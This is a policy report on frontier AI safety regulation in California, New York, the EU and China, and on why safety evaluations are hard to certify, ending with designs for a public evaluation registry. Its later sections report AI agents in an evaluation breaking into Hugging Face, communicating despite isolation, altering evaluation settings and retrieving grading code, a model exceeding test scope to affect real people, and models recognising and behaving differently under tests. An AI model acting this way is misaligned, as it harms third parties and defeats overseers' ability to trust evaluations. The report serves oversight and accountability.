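### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the version that the legislature passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final law is closer to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

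Legislators in California and New York considered requiring developers to hire outside evaluators. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill became law. New York's version met fierce opposition, and the signed text left it out. Developers in both states have to disclose only whether they used outside evaluators.

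The removals fit Meyer and Rowan's prediction that decoupled organisations resist inspection, but developers could also object to the cost, the risk to trade secrets or the shortage of qualified evaluators.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which makes major frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer that sells its models nationally probably uses the same people and systems in every state, so the Illinois rule may also affect its practices elsewhere.

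The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The White House briefly considered making developers submit such models for review before release, but according to CSIS, the executive order the White House issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Five developers have agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release.

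The White House and several leading companies added a voluntary Joint Commitment in October. Londono (2026) called it a path towards self-regulation and largely welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute.

Federal action could also remove the state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration has asked Congress for a statute that would override them. Responding to a proposal by Senator Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules, because having different rules in each state is costly and confusing.

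### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. To show that they comply, developers can follow a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

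Signatories give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million in California.

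The AI Act will also create a public database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education. Providers must register each system before selling it, and public bodies must register their use of it. Entries on policing and migration will go in a non-public section. Registration was due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

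For most uses in the database, the provider decides for itself whether its system conforms, so an entry is a self-declaration, like the Energy Star listings before 2010. The database covers systems built for particular uses, so a frontier model would not have an entry merely for being powerful.

China has the oldest of these registries. Since March 2022, online services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the internet regulator, which publishes short descriptions of the algorithms. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services have also had to pass a security assessment. The regulator had approved 302 of these services by the end of 2024, and its public list gives each one's name, provider and filing date.

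A 2024 technical standard explains what the assessment involves. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about content, such as political subversion and discrimination. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer, so that a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

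The random draw gives weaker protection than it would for drug codes in health-record software, because the provider writes the questions and can train the model on them. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to the models, which would make preparation harder. Either way, the public learns that a service passed but not its score.

### A list of auditors

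In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about people who check AI systems. Under one of them, SB 813, the state will approve independent verification organisations to assess models for safety. The scheme is voluntary (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, a court can treat an audit under the scheme as relevant to liability but not conclusive. The benefit to developers is therefore uncertain, and those with good safety practices have the most to gain from volunteering.

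AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, the people or firms that assess AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open the registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. The registry will list auditors but not their audit results, and the law does not require developers to be audited.

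The law prohibits auditors from auditing a company if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair their independence. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. A company can still choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

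A week after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to put them into effect faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, appears to bring the auditor registry forward by about a year. In the order, Newsom also asked officials to study compulsory outside checks.

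Their recommendations, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go well beyond disclosure. The state itself would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These proposals need legislation. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports on one such bill, the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

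None of the rules described here creates an official public registry of frontier safety evaluations, listing the tests each model had undergone and the results. California and the EU collect some of the necessary information but keep much of it confidential. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that confidential reports be sent to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators compare developers but would not inform the public.

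### The transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, scores companies on how much they disclose. Each company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which cover topics such as training data, computing power and model risks. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The index changed too much between editions for these averages to show a simple rise and fall. It covered ten companies in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney joined. The researchers also rewrote the indicators for 2025, partly to make them more demanding. Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions corrects for the changing list of companies but not for the new indicators.

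| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 40 |

The six developers lost an average of 11 points between 2024 and 2025, while the overall average fell by 18. New entrants with low scores therefore explain part of the fall. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the rest, but the decline was uneven, with Meta losing 29 points and Amazon only two.

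In 2023 the researchers searched for information that companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to prepare reports, and each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average. This is the best sign that the index changed what companies did, because they disclosed the new information in response to the researchers' request.

The effect depended on companies being willing to take part. The share of approached companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, and the researchers had to collect information on the rest themselves. Companies had little to lose by declining. The index also measures openness, not safety, so a company would earn points for disclosing that it had done very little testing.

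### Audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on their websites. City officials, however, do not know which employers have to publish.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

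For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. They could find audits for fewer than 5 per cent of the employers.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others may use software the law doesn't cover, since it applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance. If 200 did, it would mean 9 per cent. Some employers may also have stopped using a tool after a bad audit, in which case the law would have changed their behaviour without any public record of it.

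An investigator with the power to demand records could tell these cases apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants often cannot tell that software has scored them.

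SB 53 should be easier to enforce in this respect. Only a few companies train models on that scale, and their releases attract wide attention, so a missing report is easy to notice. Borderline cases are less clear, since outsiders often cannot tell how much computing power went into a model or whether an update changed it substantially.

### What the safety frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that developers had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. The frameworks were particularly weak on quantifying how much risk the developer would accept and on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified.

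Several of the researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger risk management, and different criteria would give different scores. A developer could reasonably object that nobody has enough data on AI disasters to state an acceptable probability, as an airline regulator can for crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between 35 and 52 per cent, because at least one developer had already written down each practice in the combined framework.

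The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies, and the best overall grade was a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than humans. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, but the panel awarded the grades independently.

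A third group of researchers, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they found public evidence for about half of the actions in their scoring scheme. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These security scores are hard to interpret, like the missing hiring audits, because a company that publishes nothing about its security may still have good security, and may have a sound reason for not describing it.

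All these assessments show that developers' published commitments were thin in 2025, but none can show whether a developer's actual tests and safeguards are better or worse than its documents suggest.

### Has SB 53 changed testing or releases?

SB 53 has made it riskier for developers to publish documents late or not at all. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would probably break California law. A company might still argue that an experimental release is not covered, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

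It is much harder to establish whether developers now test differently or hold models back. The law took effect for all large developers on the same day, so researchers had no comparison group, and the models and their dangers changed greatly during 2026. Much of the law also "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow", according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. If a company was already following those practices, the law could work as intended without changing its conduct.

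Some developers wrote new documents for the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy and dropped a commitment to pause training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that pausing would achieve little if its competitors carried on. SB 53 did not prevent the change, which fits the critics' complaint that a law built on companies' own promises lets them weaken those promises.

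A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest sign that the law can put pressure on a release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model, Fortune reported. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes, and that these were missing. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

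Before 2026 this would have been a dispute about a company's voluntary policy. The law turned it into an allegation of illegal conduct, although OpenAI had already released the model and the Midas Project had no power to sue. An ambiguous sentence also gave OpenAI a defence. Other companies could respond by writing clearer commitments or by giving themselves more discretion.

The limits of SB 53 became clearer in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

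This is unsurprising given the law's definitions. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Newsom's September order asked officials to consider a wider definition that would cover such incidents.

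California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

### The case for disclosure

Defenders of these laws argue that governments know too little about AI to write good detailed rules and would learn too late if they waited. They do not claim that publishing a document makes a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the governments' problem an evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials a way to check it. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which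 a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed a stricter bill. One of the Carnegie writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the developers' reports.

Bui's study of refineries offers some support for this argument, since any benefit of the Toxics Release Inventory there probably came through state regulation. California has similarly moved quickly from a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025 to proposals for compulsory standards in November 2026. But SB 53 did not require anyone to report one of the incidents that prompted those proposals, so the law deserves little credit for the evidence.

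The second argument is that the laws hold companies to their safety commitments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this argument, and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A voluntary promise is easiest to break when a competitor is about to release a better model, and a legal penalty makes breaking it more expensive. The penalty is useful for promises that are specific enough to enforce, so the content of the frameworks matters more than their number. It also has more effect on companies that would otherwise have abandoned a promise than on those that would have kept it anyway.

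The first official evidence from California is due soon. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so readers will not be able to tell which developer had an incident or whether it changed its testing afterwards.

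## Why safety evaluations of frontier AI are hard to certify

California and the EU now collect developers' accounts of their own safety tests, but neither certifies that a model is safe. To do that, a certification body would have to judge the underlying safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. An AI developer often has to show that a model cannot or would not do something. This is harder to establish by testing than what a refrigerator maker has to show, which is that the product does something well.

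### From a threat to a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute builds its evaluations around threats, meaning specific ways a model could lead to harm. For example, an inexperienced criminal might use a model to break into a water company's network.

Testers cannot attack a real water company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the threat. One common task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called capability elicitation. They may rewrite the instructions, give the model extra tools, train it further on similar tasks or get past its safeguards.

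The score might be the share of challenges the model solves. Testers compare it with the scores of people or earlier models. A threshold, ideally set in advance, determines which scores should make the developer act, for instance by adding safeguards.

Suppose the threshold is 50 challenges out of 100. The model solves 35 with plain instructions, 48 with standard tools and 61 after testers spend a week adapting the tools to it. All three scores are accurate, but only the last one crosses the threshold. UK AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much of a model's capability as a determined person would.

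The tasks may also be poor substitutes for the threat. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. It advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use. Human uplift studies are more direct. Researchers give some people the AI model and others ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well they do. These studies are slow, and their tasks have to be harmless, so they too are only substitutes for the threat.

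### What makes a model different from a refrigerator

#### The product changes

A safety evaluation can go out of date after a model is released. Developers update models, connect them to web search and other software, and let customers train them further. Outsiders can also increase a model's abilities by publishing better software for running it as an agent. UK AISI suggested testing again after significant changes of either kind.

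Safeguards can fail in use even when they work in a test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A laboratory test of the filters would not have revealed this. Certification of hospitals' drug-warning software had the same weakness, since it showed only that the software could give a warning.

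#### A low score may mean a weak test

Safety evaluations of frontier AI are hard to certify partly because a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, and testers can get one by not trying very hard to elicit those abilities. Appliance makers, by contrast, want a good score and work hard to get it.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. Testers who try 50 times have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes. They need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, while a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. These figures apply only if the testers use the same approach as the criminal. If they never think of it, extra attempts will not help.

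Tests can also be too easy to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR would have needed harder tasks to set a limit from testing alone.

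#### Questions leak into training

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, which can include test questions and their answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34 per cent of the tasks in HCAST, a collection from which METR drew many of its tests, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used.

If 34 out of 100 tasks have leaked, and a model solves all of them but only 40 per cent of the rest, it scores about 60 per cent, one and a half times its score on unseen tasks. This error makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, but safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

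Secret test prompts would solve the problem, but outside testers normally send their prompts to the developer's computers, where the developer can see them. In August 2026 the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Special hardware hid the prompts from Google and Google's confidential material from the testers. The pilot could not verify everything, and the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

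#### No agreed scale links a score to harm

Nobody has a way to convert a score of 61 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges into the probability or cost of an attack, whereas a household can calculate a refrigerator's running cost by multiplying its kilowatt-hours by the price of electricity.

Safety scores with the same name may not be comparable. Suppose an attack on a model's safeguards works one time in ten. A developer that counts each attempt separately will report a success rate of 10 per cent, while one that counts the safeguard as broken if any of ten attempts works will report 65 per cent. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, cite research which found that comparisons of such rates often rest on measurements that are invalid or not alike.

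Developers also set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well improve a threshold, but it also changes what "below the threshold" means from one report to the next.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but AI models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use without anyone having intended it. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models alter their behaviour accordingly and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

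A model that recognises a test might act differently elsewhere, so good behaviour in the test is ambiguous evidence. In a March review, METR (2026) saw a risk that such awareness had weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, if the developer lets them see it.

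Models have also gone outside the limits of a test. METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Those that joined the attack seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in the newsletter *AI #195*, five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Nobody can rely on the scores after such an incident without first establishing what the agents did.

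Other testers had similar problems on a smaller scale. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in UK AISI's tests and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is.

Anthropic found four more incidents in tests that an outside partner had built. The tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these cases were to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one, so the company widened the search to about 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of those, which Claude then reviewed, and Anthropic found no other case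 as serious. To check that conclusion, an outsider would need the transcripts and software that can read them, preferably not another version of the model under investigation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

### What an outsider needs in order to check a result

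A laboratory can test a refrigerator bought in a shop, but testing only the public version of an AI model has serious drawbacks. Safeguards can hide the model's real abilities, usage limits can prevent testers from making enough attempts, and testers can find dangers only after the model has been released.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels:

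| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send questions and read answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Some internal figures too, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

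The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the three access levels are an attempt at a definition. More access mainly reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that testers miss. Information also helps, because an evaluator who knows which version the developer tested, and with what safeguards, can look for what the developer left out.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. But UK AISI estimates that its most thorough assessments take several weeks, which is longer than either period.

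Developers have real reasons to limit access. A model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and technical controls can probably deal with these problems, as they do in other industries. Their evidence is mostly analogy, and few other industries have a product that a thief could copy in full.

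### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, which covers its models up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. A model is misaligned if it has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

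*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assesses that section's argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion after hearing its comments.

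The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. The reviewers gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

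A certificate that says only "no misalignment found" may be correct but rest on weak evidence, and readers could not tell from the certificate how strong the evidence was. Suppose reviewers believe before testing that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned. If the tests catch half of such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 5 per cent. If the tests catch 95 per cent of them, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 per cent.

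The reviewers' reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. A refrigerator that passes this year will probably still pass next year if its maker changes nothing. But if an AI model passes because it is not yet very capable, its result is little evidence that its successor will pass, even if the developer uses the same safeguards and tests.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests.

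In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator with extensive private data could therefore agree with the developer about the danger but disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

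For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided far more information than it had for the misalignment review. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. The better access helped METR, which could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to take its word for much of the reasoning.

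Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish criticism. Vishwarupe and colleagues used another Anthropic release, Claude Mythos Preview, as an example of missing evidence because they considered the company's disclosure the most cooperative available. Developers that commission no outside reviews will have fewer published faults. METR did not charge for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, which avoids the conflict of interest that the paid auditors in Gujarat faced, but it still depends on developers for access. Anthropic could also edit the summary of that evaluation before METR approved the final text.

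METR has begun to assess whole companies as well as single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they used internally. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments like this much more promising for misalignment than testing each model at release. They can cover models that a company uses but has not released, and they do not go out of date with each new launch.

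### Making safety claims reproducible

In most research, other people can repeat an experiment to check the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to check. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list each safety claim in a paper and the material needed to evaluate it.

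Authors would normally publish the material behind a safety evaluation, including the questions, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. If publication could help someone cause harm, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead. If the authors could not share it even in confidence, they could mention the result as context but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

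The last rule is the most useful because it penalises secrecy without forcing anyone to publish instructions for weapons. But developers make most of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports on their own websites, where a conference has no authority, and a strict rule might keep some developers from submitting papers at all.

Repeating a test confirms only its score. Engineers could have repeated Europe's old fuel test many times and got the same misleading figure. Repeating a safety evaluation would expose miscounted answers and selective reporting, but linking the score to real harm would still require separate evidence.

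### Whether weak measurements are worth publishing

In its early period, the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed in February 2025) wrote that the science of evaluation was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. Its methods have developed since, but the International AI Safety Report found that testing has become harder, which suggests that certification is still difficult.

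The institute still valued evaluations for checking companies' claims, finding weak safeguards that developers could then fix, and warning governments about new AI abilities. None of these uses requires a verdict that the model is safe. A tester who breaks a safeguard has found a definite weakness, even if failing to break it would have proved little.

Rough measurements can also show a trend. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) published an account of the measure's limits by one of its developers. He stood by the core results but thought many people overstated their precision. He also corrected the common misreading that the time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own.

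AI time horizons had risen about sixfold in the previous nine months. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true rise would be between about 2.7-fold and 13.5-fold, which is large even at the low end. But the same error would make a pass mark almost useless for models close to it. If the limit were ten hours and a model measured eight, its true time horizon could be from about five to twelve hours.

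Publishing the limits helps only if readers understand them. The METR researcher wrote his account because so many people had not, and Houde's estimates for refrigerators suggest that a simple mark leads some buyers to rely less on the exact figures. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but anyone who read only that would not know that the reviewers doubted Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

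## How a public registry of AI safety evaluations could be built

In its October review of Anthropic, METR reached a reassuring conclusion but expressed doubts about the evidence for it. A useful public registry would have to record both. The registry could take one of three forms. A pass list would name the models that meet a standard, as Energy Star does for refrigerators. A report archive would collect evaluation reports in a common format. In a prospective registry, testers would enter each test before running it and add the result later, as in clinical-trial registries.

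No government publishes a registry of safety evaluations for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, but a private company comes close. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes rates instead of a verdict. Because it tests models after release, it does not need developers' help, but it cannot warn anyone before a release or cover models that developers use only internally.

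### A list of models that passed

A certifier might list only models whose safeguards against chemical-weapons requests fail in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. By Gray Swan's November measurements, GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify at 1.4 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon would narrowly miss at 5.7 per cent. The listing would give Google a strong reason to close the gap but give OpenAI no reason to go further, and a developer with a 40 per cent failure rate might not try to qualify. Refrigerator makers made many models that only just met the Energy Star threshold for similar reasons.

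The listing would also overstate the protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer could comply only on paper by training its model to refuse the certifier's known attacks, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in the 16 test codes. The certifier would therefore need a steady supply of new attacks. Gray Swan gets some of its attacks from public competitions, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes.

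Tests of dangerous abilities are a worse basis for a list of models that passed, because a model passes when it fails the tasks, so a developer can get it listed by putting little effort into the test.

### An archive of reports in a common format

The digital-rights group CDT (2025) told the experts advising California that companies assess the same risk with different technical methods, which makes direct comparison difficult. A common format would help. The most detailed one is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A report that follows it states:

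- the threat that the test stands for, and which results would rule the danger in or out
- how the testers wrote and marked the questions
- the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the methods used to draw out its abilities
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- how people, or some other yardstick, did on the same test
- how the developer reached its conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, and who disagreed

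McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a public set of biology questions but changed them from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but scores on OpenAI's version could not be compared with scores on the original.

A common format could change what developers do as well as what they write. An empty box for the number of runs is easy to notice, and sometimes the simplest way to fill it is to do more runs. American water suppliers may have improved partly because compiling their reports taught them about their own operations.

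A developer could fill in every box for a test that was too easy, because STREAM sets a standard for reporting and does not judge the test itself. A developer could also leave out unflattering tests, or test a model only with its safeguards switched on, which hides what it could do if someone got past them. Published results may also go unchecked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside scoring of developers' policies, gave Anthropic's policy 90 per cent for sharing evaluation results but only 50 per cent for replication, because the policy did not require outsiders to repeat the tests.

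#### The model registry proposal

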